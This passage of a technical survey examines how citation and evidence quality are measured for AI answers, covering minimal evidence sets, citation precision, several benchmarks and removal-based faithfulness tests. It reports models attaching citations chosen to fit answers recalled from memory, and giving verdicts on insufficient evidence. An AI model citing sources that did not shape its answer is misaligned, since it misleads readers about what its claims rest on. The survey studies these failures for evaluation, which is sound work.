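If a passage F states the 20% growth outright, {F} is the minimum set, while {A, B} and {A, C} are minimal but not minimum. The smallest set isn't necessarily the best evidence, because a reader can redo the calculation from A and B but has to trust the figure in F.

Finding a minimal set is much easier than finding a minimum one. A grader can start with everything the system cited, try removing each unit in turn, and leave it out if the rest still support the claim. This takes one check per unit, but the result depends on the order. Starting from {A, B, F}, a grader who tries A first ends up with {F}, while one who tries F first ends up with {A, B}. To be sure of finding a minimum set, the grader may have to compare many combinations. For example, 28 passages can form 24,157 different sets of one to four passages.

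### Citation precision

ALCE measures citation precision alongside citation recall. A citation counts as irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement on its own and the other citations still support the statement without it. A citation scores 1 if it isn't irrelevant and all the statement's citations together support the statement, and 0 otherwise. Citation precision is the average of these scores.

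The table compares this score with the share of citations left after removing surplus ones one at a time.

| Claim | Citations | Irrelevant under the rule | Citation precision | Share left after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net income grew 20% in 2015 | {A, B} | None | 1 | 1 |
| Net income grew 20% in 2015 | {A, B, D} | D | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Net income grew 20% in 2015 | {A, B, C} | B and C | 1/3 | 2/3 |
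| 2015 net income was 600 million | {B, D} | D | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2015 net income was 600 million | {B, C} | None | 1 | 1/2 |

The rule works well when the surplus passage is off the subject, like D, but not when two passages repeat each other. {A, B} and {A, C} are each enough to support the 20% claim, so B and C both count as irrelevant, although removing both would leave the claim unsupported. The system therefore loses two thirds of its score on that claim. For the claim about 2015 income, B and C each support the statement alone, so neither can count as irrelevant, and the system loses nothing for the surplus citation.

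The score also depends on the judge that decides whether the evidence supports the answer. If a lenient judge accepts B alone as proof of 20% growth, A becomes irrelevant and {A, B} scores only 1/2. The CAQA tests showed that judges often mistake partial support for full support, so they can make necessary evidence look unnecessary.

### Minimal evidence groups

Citation precision grades the citations a system has already chosen. In *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead search a list of candidate passages for the best sets. A minimal evidence group must fully support the claim and contain no redundant pieces. It must also have as few pieces as possible, which makes it a minimum set despite the name.

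#### Why the search is hard

When a claim breaks down into separate facts, as the 20% claim does into the figures for 2014 and 2015, the task is to choose the fewest passages that cover every fact. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Li and colleagues show that any set cover problem can be rewritten as a search for a minimal evidence group, so that search is at least as hard.

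They reduce the work by starting with single passages and building up:

1. A model labels each passage as fully supporting the claim, partially supporting it or not supporting it.
2. If any passages fully support the claim, the search returns each of them as a group and stops.
3. Otherwise, the search discards the passages that give no support and combines the partially supporting ones, skipping combinations that a second prompt judges redundant.
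4. The model labels these larger sets, and the search continues until it finds full support or reaches a size limit.

This should work on the original four passages. The search discards D, rejects {B, C} as redundant, and returns both {A, B} and {A, C}. If F is among the candidates, the search returns {F} without testing the pairs.

#### When the search discards necessary evidence

The third step assumes that every part of a minimal group gives at least partial support by itself. This is reasonable when a claim is a list of facts, such as offices in Lyon and Porto, but it can fail when the claim has to be inferred. B gives only the 2015 figure, from which a reader can't tell whether income rose or fell. If the model labels B as giving no support, the search discards it and can't find {A, B}. The same could happen to A and C. Chains of facts have this problem too, since a passage about where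 Ines was born looks irrelevant to a claim about a film's director until another passage names her as the director.

The prompt reduces this risk by defining partial support as evidence that needs other evidence to establish the claim. But the model has to judge B without seeing A, and it scored worst on the partial support label. Its F1 for that label was 0.464 on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, and 0.085 on SciFact, where it recognised about 4 of 42 partially supporting sets.

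#### Results

The table shows how many predicted groups exactly matched one chosen by human annotators. All the methods used PaLM 2-L, a model from 2023, so these results are out of date.

| Method | WiCE | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the group in one prompt | 0.456 | 0.243 |
| Judge each sentence separately | 0.568 | 0.479 |
| Judge each sentence separately, then remove redundant ones | 0.570 | 0.479 |
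| Build up groups step by step | 0.640 | 0.591 |

The step-by-step search did best, but more than half of its advantage over the single prompt came from judging sentences separately. Checking combinations added about 7 points on WiCE and 11 on SciFact. The search also found a smaller share of the reference sentences than any other method, as one would expect if it sometimes discards necessary evidence.

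WiCE is a weak test of combinations of sentences because most of its claims need only one. The smallest human-marked group averaged 1.31 sentences. The annotators also tended to include extra sentences for context, and some reference groups contain others. A prediction with surplus evidence can therefore count as an exact match, so Li and colleagues treat the scores as agreement with annotators rather than proof that a group is minimal.

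A further test suggests that the smaller groups lose little information. PaLM 2-L wrote a claim using only the selected evidence. Its wording matched the original claim about as closely when it used the search's groups, which averaged 39.5 words, as when it used the 85 words selected by judging sentences separately. The method's worst-case running time is too long for a live product, so the authors recommend it for building datasets.

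The search also assumes that extra evidence never undoes support, and the researchers excluded contradictory evidence to keep the problem simple. Passage E, the later correction that puts 2015 income at 550 million, breaks that assumption because {A, B} supports 20% growth but {A, B, E} doesn't. A search for the smallest supporting set would return {A, B} and omit E, the passage the reader most needs. Citation precision has a similar fault. If a system claims 20% growth and cites all three passages, E either counts as irrelevant or makes the judge reject the claim, so the system would score higher by leaving out the correction.

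### MiniVer-V

*MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) avoids the need for partial-support labels by collecting enough evidence first and pruning it afterwards. The benchmark has 195 short videos, mostly from Chinese social media, each with a factual claim. An evidence unit is a description of a frame, a piece of the speech transcript or a web search result, and each video has about 28 units on average. A system has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

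Their method ranks the units by relevance and puts up to ten of them in a pool. It selects units from the pool one at a time until a model judges, with at least 80% confidence, that the selected units are enough for a verdict. If the pool runs out first, the method reports that the evidence is insufficient. Otherwise, it tries removing each selected unit.

This method handles B better because a passage can be relevant to a claim without supporting it on its own. If the ranking is B, C, A, F, the model should judge the evidence sufficient after the first three passages, and pruning will then remove B or C. The method never reaches F, so the result is minimal but not minimum.

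#### Comparing the selection with a human one

The paper defines two measures that compare the units a system selects with a human reference set. Minimality precision is ordinary precision, the fraction of selected units that are in the reference set. The size ratio is the number of selected units divided by the number of reference units.

The next table applies them to the net income example, with {A, B} as the reference.

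| Selected | Minimality precision | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| {A, C} | 0.5 | 1 |
| {A, D} | 0.5 | 1 |
| {B} | 1 | 0.5 |

Neither measure distinguishes {A, C}, which is complete and minimal, from {A, D}, which doesn't establish the claim. {B} is incomplete but has perfect precision, so these scores mean little without a separate check of completeness.

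With Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, the method had an average minimality precision of 0.899. It selected an average of 4.46 units, about 19% more than the 3.74 in the human sets. Its selection contained the whole human set for 92.8% of videos and matched it exactly for 71.8%.

These figures may overstate how well the method finds minimal evidence. The paper's three authors did the annotation, and the reference set contains every unit that at least two of them chose. Voting on individual units doesn't always produce a complete and minimal set. If the annotators chose {A, B}, {A, C} and {F}, the reference would be {A}, which is incomplete. If they chose {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, it would be {A, B, C}, which isn't minimal.

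The sizes of the human sets are also odd. Fifteen contain exactly ten units, the most the method can select, while only two contain nine and none contains more than ten. The annotators could choose from all the units, usually more than 20, so the cluster at ten is hard to explain if they worked independently of the method's output.

#### A small set is not always a sufficient one

Using less evidence made little difference to the verdicts. Macro-F1 was 0.510 with the 4.5 selected units and 0.518 with nearly all the evidence, but the sample is small, so the true loss could be as large as 8 points. In a version that always gave a verdict, pruning reduced the average from 5.4 units to 4.1 without significantly changing the score. Surplus evidence therefore doesn't seem to have hurt the model's verdicts much, and removing it mostly benefits the reader.

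However, only 54% of the method's verdicts were correct. For 36 of the 59 videos whose evidence was insufficient, it accepted a small set as enough and gave a verdict anyway. Every unit in such a set may be necessary by the model's own standard, but the set still doesn't establish the verdict.

The size of an evidence set is a poor measure of minimality on its own. Qwen2.5-72B produced the smallest sets, finishing with a single unit for 60% of videos, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Qwen stopping too early. Its verdicts were also significantly worse than when it saw all the evidence, which wasn't true of the other two models.

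### Minimal sets from database queries

For claims about a database, a program can work out a minimal set from the logic of the claim. Database researchers use the word provenance for a record of which rows produced a result. One way to write it uses multiplication for evidence that works together and addition for alternatives. The provenance of the 20% claim would be:

A × B + A × C + F

Each term is a minimal set, so the formula lists all three.

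*Evergreen*, by Lee, Han and colleagues, uses this approach to check machine-written summaries of large tables, such as 1,600 reviews of a restaurant. A language model translates a claim into a database query and labels the reviews, for example by whether each one praises the chicken salad. *Evergreen* then uses ordinary logic to derive the verdict and one minimal set of reviews that justifies it. The size of that set depends on the kind of claim.

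| Claim | Evidence if true | Evidence if false |
|---|---|---|
| Some reviewers enjoy the chicken salad | One review that praises it | Every review |
| At least five vegetarians enjoyed the burgers | Five such reviews | Every relevant review, or enough to rule out five |
| No review mentions vegan options | Every review | One review that mentions them |

A minimal set can therefore be very large. To prove that most of a restaurant's 1,603 reviews are positive, a system would have to cite 802 positive ones. Evergreen can reduce the work by labelling a sample of reviews and stopping once a statistical estimate is precise enough, but the cited reviews then justify an estimate instead of proving the claim.

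The guarantee of minimality also assumes that the query and the labels are right. In Evergreen's test, the language model wrote correct queries for all 16 claims, a small sample. Errors in the labels matter most when a single review decides the verdict. Suppose none of 1,600 reviews praises a dish, but the model wrongly labels 1% of them as praise. Evergreen would stop at the first of these 16 or so false examples and declare the claim true. A reader could catch the mistake by opening the one cited review, but the system has no second example to compare it with.

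### The size of the evidence unit

Whether a set is minimal also depends on how the grader divides the sources. If A, B and C are sentences in one paragraph, the paragraph is a minimal set when the grader divides sources into paragraphs, but it contains one unnecessary sentence when the grader divides them into sentences.

*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that small units make models cite worse, even though they seem better for the reader. The researchers gave four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, long documents divided into units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models always saw the whole document, and only the size of the citable units changed. The researchers compared statements that cited a similar number of sentences in total, such as a statement citing eight single sentences and one citing a single eight-sentence unit.

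The main score, citation F1, combines recall (whether the cited text supports the statement) with precision (the share of cited units that contain something relevant). It was usually highest when each unit was four or eight sentences long. For example, when Llama-3.3-70B cited 8 to 15 sentences, it scored 0.372 with single-sentence units and 0.667 with eight-sentence units.

The abstract reports that forcing models to cite small units degrades attribution quality by 16% to 276%. A score can't fall by more than 100%, so these percentages must be the gains from switching to the best unit size. The rise from 0.372 to 0.667 is a 79% gain, but the same difference measured as a loss is 44%. Some gains were also much smaller than 16%. Llama-3.1-8B improved by only 2.2% in one comparison, where the smallest unit was two sentences.

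Much of the difference may come from how the score measures precision. Suppose A and B are two of the eight sentences in a paragraph. A model that cites the eight sentences separately has a precision of 2/8, because six of them are irrelevant. A model that cites the paragraph as one unit has a precision of 1. Both cite the same text and have full recall, but their F1 scores are 0.4 and 1.

The comparison may also involve different kinds of statements. With eight-sentence units, any statement with one citation falls into the 8-to-15 group, but with single-sentence units, a statement falls into that group only if the model cited at least eight sentences, perhaps because the statement was complicated or because the model cited too much.

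Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of precision favours large units, but reply that a model able to identify the right sentence would cite only that one and keep its precision high. That is fair, but it shows that models cite unnecessary sentences, not that their evidence is less complete. Recall was highest with units of one or two sentences in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and citation length.

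Medium-sized units may also suit readers. The researchers checked 200 statements without knowing which model or unit size had produced them. They found that units of one or two sentences often lacked the context needed to verify a claim, while units of 16 or more were tiring to read. They preferred units of four or eight. This practical experience is useful, but it is the researchers' own, and they didn't measure how quickly or accurately readers could check units of each size.

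### What people add and remove

The measures so far treat every surplus citation as a fault. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) instead asked people to improve a system's citations. Annotators saw a question, ten retrieved passages and an answer with citations. They edited the citations for each sentence that drew on the passages, then rated the original citations from 1 to 5. The answers came from four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

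| Edit | Reason | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | No problem | 67.8% |
| Add | Necessary evidence is missing | 11.3% |
| Add | Another source would make the claim more credible | 6.7% |
| Add | A better source should replace one already cited | 1.4% |
| Delete | The citation is irrelevant and could mislead | 6.9% |
| Delete | Other citations already provide enough support | 4.5% |
| Delete | A better source is available | 1.3% |

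Annotators added a source for credibility more often than they deleted one for redundancy. The researchers also estimated that additions were associated with a larger drop in the rating than deletions were. People seem to mind a missing source more than an unnecessary one.

Citation precision did not reflect these preferences well. Across whole answers, its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.17, compared with 0.67 for an automatic version of CiteEval in which GPT-4o proposes edits and rates the citations. Some of that gap is expected, because GPT-4o received guidelines similar to the annotators' and the ratings covered missing as well as surplus evidence. But a stronger judge doesn't seem enough to fix precision. A related precision measure that used GPT-4o had a correlation of −0.04, compared with 0.53 for the corresponding recall measure.

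Xu and colleagues also object that these scores are based only on the cited passages. If the best available passage supports only part of a sentence, citing it is more useful than citing nothing, but the citation gets the lowest precision score. CiteEval compares the citations with everything the system retrieved, so it can account for cases where nothing better was available.

### Is corroboration surplus?

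Minimality and credibility can conflict under CiteEval's categories. Suppose a system cites A and B. An annotator could add C to make the 2015 figure more credible. But if the system had cited C from the start, another annotator could delete it as redundant. Both edits would fit CiteEval's definitions, and neither definition depends on whether the extra source is independent.

A second independent source can make a claim much more credible. Suppose two publications each misreport a figure 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time, and they will agree on the same wrong figure even less often. A rule that deletes one of the sources as surplus removes a good reason to believe the figure.

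But if one publication copied its figure from the other, both will be wrong 5% of the time, and the second adds almost nothing. C is a summary that repeats B, so its figure is probably copied. C might help a reader spot a misprint in B, but it can't reveal that the company miscalculated its income. An auditor could find that error by recalculating the figure from the company's records. All the automatic measures in this section would treat the auditor's report and the summary alike, because both establish the same fact as B.

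It can be hard to tell whether sources are independent. One claim in MiniVer-V is that a drug created with ChatGPT and AlphaFold halved the tumour of a Sydney entrepreneur's dog. The method and the human annotators selected the same four of 74 units: a garbled piece of transcript and three web pages. Chen and colleagues describe the pages as independent confirmations. But by their own account, one page relays confirmation from the entrepreneur himself, and the other two may also depend on what he told reporters, so a reader who sees three sources may be relying on one person's word.

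The conflict largely disappears if a grader judges support and corroboration separately. Evidence supports a claim if the claim follows from it, and {A, B} is enough for that. Corroboration gives the reader a reason to accept the evidence itself. A system could present A and B as the basis for its claim and list the auditor's report separately as corroboration. A grader could then require the basis to be minimal and the corroboration to be independent. CiteEval comes closest to this by letting annotators add a source for credibility, but a copy can earn the same credit as an independent check.

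## Faithfulness: does the answer depend on the evidence?

Evidence can be complete and minimal without having influenced the answer. For example, a model may get the company's results from its training data and still cite A and B.

A reader who only wants to verify the 20% may not care whether the model used passages A and B, because the passages are enough to check the answer. Dependence matters more when the sources change. If the company corrects its 2015 income to 550 million and passage B gives the new figure, a model that uses B will answer 10%, but one that relies on memory may keep answering 20% and citing the same passages.

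### Citations chosen to fit the answer

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite. In their example, someone asks for the capital of Germany. One document says that the capital is Berlin, and another says that Berlin has the best night-life. A model can read the answer in the first document and cite it, or it can recall "Berlin", look for a document that agrees, and cite the same one. The output is identical in both cases. It differs only if the search is careless, for instance if the model cites the night-life document because it contains the word "Berlin".

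By their definition, a citation is faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. This is stricter than dependence alone, because it also requires support. Systems that write an answer first and attach matching documents afterwards can't meet this definition, because those documents can't have affected the answer. A model that writes the answer and citations together might meet it, but isn't guaranteed to.

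The researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", added each phrase to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone states no fact, so a model that cites documents for the facts they state should ignore it.

| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
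|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure comes from one type of planted document and isn't the rate for ordinary citations. The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The documents the model originally cited could still be in its input, so it may have taken the answer from them and then added citations by superficial word matching. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the added text might also change how the model reaches its answer. The study tested only one model, which is now old, so the distinction it draws is more useful than its percentages.

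### Two removal tests

The usual formulas come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020 for models that mark the words behind a decision. They compare the probability of the model's answer on the full input with its probability on two altered inputs:

- Removal drop = p(answer, full input) − p(answer, input without the evidence)
- Keep-only drop = p(answer, full input) − p(answer, evidence alone)

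The removal drop should be large if the answer depends on the evidence, and the keep-only drop should be small if the evidence alone is enough to produce the answer. The table shows two invented cases.

| Case | Full input | Without the evidence | Evidence alone | Removal drop | Keep-only drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the evidence | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| The answer barely needs it | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

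The keep-only drop is the same in both cases, so it can't show by itself that the answer depends on the evidence. A model that already knows the answer will probably give that answer regardless of the text it sees.

ERASER calls the removal drop "comprehensiveness" and the keep-only drop "sufficiency". Comprehensiveness concerns what the model relied on, so it differs from completeness in this report, which concerns what a reader needs to establish the claim.

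A small removal drop has at least two possible explanations: the model may already know the answer, or the rest of the input may contain a copy of the evidence. Running the model again without any documents helps to tell them apart. If the probability falls to 0.28, the answer depends on the documents but not on this particular passage. If it stays at 0.87, the answer hardly depends on any of them.

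*Contributive Attribution for Question Answering via Tree-based Context Pruning* (Pirenne, Lambrechts and colleagues) defines the evidence behind an answer as the smallest set of sentences that meets two conditions. Keeping only those sentences must leave the answer nearly as probable as with the full input, and removing them must leave it nearly as improbable as with no documents. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.90 with the documents and 0.87 without them, the smallest set may be empty, in which case no sentence gets credit for an answer the model would probably give without the documents. The conditions need some tolerance because even an irrelevant sentence changes the probability slightly.

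Many newer methods compare logarithms of probabilities. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can be tiny even when the model is fairly confident. ERASER's formula subtracts probabilities, so it scores a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 as 0.01 and a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 as 0.45. Both falls are halvings, so the difference in natural logarithms is 0.69 in both cases.

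### ContextCite: many random removals

Removing passages one at a time gives no credit to either of two copies, since the model can always use the one that remains. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, removes many combinations instead:

1. It randomly keeps or removes each sentence of the input.
2. It calculates how probable the model's original answer is, given what remains.
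3. It repeats this, for example 32 times.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

Suppose the model gives "20%" a probability of 0.90 when it can see both years' figures and 0.30 otherwise. With passages A to D, there are 16 possible versions of the input. An ordinary linear fit to all of them gives these weights:

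| Passage | Drop when only this passage is removed | Weight in the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| A (2014 figure) | 0.60 | 2.28 |
| B (2015 figure) | 0 | 0.76 |
| C (copy of B) | 0 | 0.76 |
| D (headcount) | 0 | 0 |

The random removals show that B and C matter, because some versions of the input lack one of them and the answer then depends on the other. But a linear model can only add weights, so it can't express "A, and either B or C". It predicts a probability of about 0.66 for A alone, although the true value in the example is 0.30. ContextCite also tends to set most weights to zero, so its exact scores would differ from these.

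Removing text many times also takes time. Pirenne and colleagues found that ContextCite took 5.8 seconds per HotpotQA question with 32 runs. Their own method, TreeFinder, scores large chunks first, then divides the best ones. It took about as long despite using 47 runs, because many runs used only a short piece of text. TracLLM, another method that narrows the text step by step, needed 293 runs and 25.6 seconds. None of the three was best on every dataset.

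### SelfCite: training a model with removal tests

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use both removal tests to improve a model's citations. They add the logarithmic removal drop to a score for how well the answer holds up with the evidence alone. The full-input terms cancel, which leaves:

reward = log p(statement, evidence alone) − log p(statement, input without the evidence)

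In the two cases above, the reward would be log(0.85 / 0.30) = 1.04 when the answer depends on the evidence and log(0.85 / 0.88) = −0.03 when it barely does.

For each statement in an answer, the model generates ten lists of citations, some of them identical, and the method keeps the one with the highest reward. The researchers then trained the model on the selected lists so that it would write better citations on the first attempt. They tested a model with 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions about long documents.

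| Version | Average citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 |
| Choosing among ten lists | 77.5 |
| Training on the chosen lists | 77.9 |
| Training, then choosing | 79.1 |

GPT-4o scored the citations for support, so the total gain of 5.3 points measures support rather than faithfulness. The gain suggests that citations the model depends on are also more likely to support its statements. Citing more text explains only part of the gain. On HotpotQA, always choosing the longest list raised F1 from 64.1 to 65.1, while using the reward raised it to 68.8.

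The reward can conflict with minimality. Suppose the model states that 2015 net income was 600 million, which B and C each establish. If it cites only B, the reward is about zero, because removing B changes little while C remains. If it cites both, removing them takes the fact away. If the statement's probability is 0.90 with them and 0.30 without them, the reward is 1.10, so the method would score the redundant citation higher.

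The method also compares only the candidate lists for one statement. If the model wrote the statement from memory, every list may have a reward near zero, but the method still keeps the best one.

### CUE-R: remove, replace or duplicate

*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) gave models five passages for each HotpotQA question, then removed one, replaced it with a related passage that doesn't support the answer, or added a second copy of it. Where possible, it changed a passage from the reference evidence that the model reported using, so the effects are probably larger than they would be for a random passage.

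| Change | Qwen-3 8B, correct answers | GPT-5.2, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 69% |
| Remove | 28.5% | 48% |
| Replace | 27.0% | 49% |
| Duplicate | 58.5% | 67% |

Qwen answered 22% of questions correctly with no documents, so losing one passage lowered its accuracy most of the way to that level. GPT-5.2 lost fewer correct answers. It may know more of the answers or make better use of the remaining passages, but Jain and Vedam didn't run it without documents. Replacing the passage did about as much harm as removing it, even though the number of passages stayed the same. This also helps rule out the objection that removal hurts the model only by shortening the prompt.

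Duplication hardly affected accuracy, but the passages the models reported using sometimes changed. The paper combines changes in these reports, the answer and the stated confidence into one score. Qwen averaged 0.074, which the paper calls significantly different from zero. That comparison means little because the score can't be negative and its baseline is zero by definition. Rerunning the unchanged prompt would show how much of the 0.074 is ordinary variation between runs.

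#### When two passages interact

Jain and Vedam also tested 51 questions for which the model had received two supporting passages. Removing one lowered the answer's F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 0.205 on average, and removing the other lowered it by 0.186. Removing both lowered it by 0.493.

For most questions, one of the two passages accounted for nearly all the harm from removing both. Removing both harmed performance more than the worse single removal for only 19.6% of questions, and the average excess was 0.046. The abstract nevertheless concludes that removing both "harms performance far more than either single removal". The averages for single removals look small partly because they mix questions where the first passage mattered with questions where the second did.

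The figures also imply that removing a passage sometimes improved the answer. If the worse single removal caused an average loss of 0.493 − 0.046 = 0.447, that is more than the two average losses added together (0.391). This can happen only if some of the losses were negative.

The most useful result is that for 13.7% of the questions, about seven of the 51, the answer survived the removal of either passage alone but failed when both were removed. The paper describes the passages as complementary, but the pattern suggests that either one was enough. If both had been necessary, as A and B are when no copy of B exists, removing either would have made the answer fail. Tests that remove one passage at a time therefore miss an answer's dependence on passages that can substitute for each other.

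### ProvenAI: citation and influence as separate scores

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) scores the answer, its citations and the influence of each document separately. In a test on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 53.5% correctly, and the titles it cited matched the reference evidence with an average F1 of 71.6%. Many wrong answers must therefore have cited at least some of the right documents.

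To measure influence, the system removes one document, generates the answer again and compares the two outputs. Changes in the answer's wording count for 80% of the influence score and changes in its citations for 20%. Each document then gets one of four labels.

| | High influence | Low influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

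These labels help describe mismatches between what a model cites and what affects its output. But the researchers switched off the influence test in the full run because it needs about 11 runs per question, so the evidence for a mismatch is one worked example. In that example, the model correctly answered that the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited both correct documents. Of the ten documents the model received, the system labelled one "used", one a "hallucinated citation", seven "uncited influential" and one "low influence".

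Even that example is doubtful. The average influence score was 0.97 out of 1. If this is the average over all ten documents, no document, including the citation labelled "hallucinated", can have scored below about 0.65. Removing almost any document seems to have led the model to reword its answer, and the score counts rewording as influence. The cut-off between high and low influence is also at least the median score, so a document can fall into the low group because others scored slightly higher.

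### Answering without the evidence

Removing all the evidence shows how much of a benchmark score a model could get from memory. Brilli and Georgila (2026) did this in *Identity or Evidence?* with 286 gene-disease pairs. For each pair, Claude Opus 5 received a dossier of genetic and other data and had to predict whether a drug programme that had completed phase 2 clinical trials went further.

| What the model saw | Accuracy |
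|---|---|
| Names and dossier | 0.783 |
| Dossier with the names hidden | 0.531 |
| Names without the dossier | 0.836 |

Always giving the more common answer would have scored 0.521. The model did well when it had the names, with or without the dossier, but did little better than this baseline when it had only the dossier.

The researchers then asked the model to recall the recorded outcome instead of predicting it, and allowed "don't know" as an answer. It gave an outcome for 238 pairs, with an accuracy of 0.836 (the match with the figure in the table is a coincidence). Its earlier predictions for the same pairs, made without the dossier, had an accuracy of 0.849. The two sets of answers agreed for 93.7% of the pairs. The model could also roughly recall how many drug programmes a commercial database listed for a pair, which it couldn't have worked out from biology.

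The results make it likely that the model had access to information about recorded outcomes, but they don't prove that it used recall to make its predictions. Whether it recognised a pair was not clearly related to its prediction for that pair. Hiding the names also prevents legitimate reasoning, since a biologist would want to know which gene the data describe.

The dossier contained little useful information, so the results don't show that the model ignores evidence in general either. A simple statistical model trained on the dossier's 17 genetic features scored 0.495 on these pairs. When Brilli and Georgila added a line that gave the right outcome 95% of the time, Claude's accuracy rose to 0.962.

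A second experiment used 96 biology questions, each with a passage containing the answer. The researchers hid part of the passage but left the names in it visible, then repeated the test with the names hidden too.

| Words of the passage hidden | Accuracy with names | Accuracy without names |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 33% | 0.958 | 0.948 |
| 66% | 0.865 | 0.771 |
| 100% | 0.531 | 0.396 |

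When the model had the full passage, hiding the names made no difference, so it probably didn't need to recognise the subject. The names helped more when the model had less of the passage. The same model may therefore use the evidence when it settles the answer and rely more on memory when it doesn't, so a result from one benchmark may not apply to another.

### Changing what the evidence says

A faithful answer should change when the evidence changes. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of contexts for the same question. One contains the information needed to answer it, and the other is nearly identical but lacks a key fact. The researchers told models to answer only from the context and to say "I don't know" if it wasn't enough. In this paper, faithfulness therefore includes abstaining when the evidence is insufficient.

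| Model | Answers when a key fact is missing | Abstains when the context is sufficient | Right answer with the fact, abstains without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |

Of the 39 models tested, 35 answered without enough information more often than they needlessly abstained. Reasoning before answering roughly doubled Qwen3.6-27B's rate of unsupported answers, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did well with reasoning.

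All the models sometimes gave the correct answer despite the missing fact, which Zhang and colleagues call internal knowledge leakage. In most model families, larger models did this more often. Memory is a likely cause, but some of the altered contexts may still have contained enough information to answer the question. For questions that need several facts, the researchers replaced one fact marked in HotpotQA or a similar dataset, but some HotpotQA questions don't need every marked fact. Qwen3.6-27B without reasoning answered 41.3% of these multi-fact questions after the change, compared with 21% to 26% on the other three sets.

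Contexts that contradict real-world facts give stronger evidence that memory interferes. On the same questions, Qwen3.6-27B without reasoning gave the answer stated in the context 88.4% of the time when the context was true and 47.4% when it was false. It abstained in 12.9% of the false cases and gave some other answer in about 40%. A model that relied only on the text should have scored about the same on both versions.

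This test has a practical advantage over removal because the input still contains an answer, so the model has no reason to abstain. But a model that refuses to repeat a document's obvious error may serve a reader better, even though it is less faithful to the evidence.

### How far to trust a removal test

#### Unnatural inputs

Removing a passage can change the meaning of what remains. Suppose B reads "The following year, it rose to 600 million". Without A, a reader can't tell which year or which figure B refers to. If the answer fails after A is removed, it may have depended on A's figure, or B may have become unclear without A. Pirenne and colleagues describe this problem and also note that a model may fail to use a fact in a long document but use it in a shortened version. The keep-only test would then credit evidence that the model hadn't used in its original answer.

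Deleting a section also changes the prompt's length and format. In Brilli and Georgila's clinical test, removing the dossier raised accuracy from 0.783 to 0.836. Accuracy was also lower with another pair's dossier, or with scrambled numbers, than with no dossier. But the dossiers had so little useful content that the comparison can't show which aspect of the prompt caused the difference. Brilli and Georgila recommend testing a replacement only where the original evidence is known to be informative.

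#### Hidden probabilities and random variation

The formulas require the probability of the original answer under each altered input, which many commercial services don't reveal. Faizan and Alharthi compared the wording of answers instead because their software didn't provide probabilities. Wording is a crude substitute because it can stay the same when the probabilities change. If the probability of a word falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a model that always picks the most probable word will still write it.

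Researchers can instead run the model many times and count how often it gives the same answer. This works for large effects, since ten runs of each version would usually be enough to see a fall from 0.90 to 0.30. To distinguish 0.90 from 0.88 with reasonable confidence, they would need at least 2,000 runs of each, so they could easily miss a weak dependence. They would also have to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

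Single runs are harder still to interpret, because an answer may change even when the evidence doesn't. Researchers can measure this by running the original prompt again. Brilli and Georgila did so for a set of prompts that named no gene or disease, and accuracy was 0.818 both times. Individual answers can still change while the average stays the same, so testing one document's influence requires repeated runs of that question.

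#### Dependence on evidence the model misuses

A model can depend entirely on its evidence and still use it incorrectly. Suppose a model reads A and B but divides the 100 million increase by the 2015 figure instead of the 2014 one, and answers that net income grew 16.7%. Removing either passage might make that answer far less probable. The answer would then pass the removal test, and a judge that checks whether the evidence supports the answer would have to catch the error.

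An answer may also depend on worthless evidence. In another version of their test, Brilli and Georgila gave the added line a random outcome instead of one that was usually right. Claude followed the line in every case, and its accuracy fell to 0.479.

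## Combining evidence scores with answer correctness

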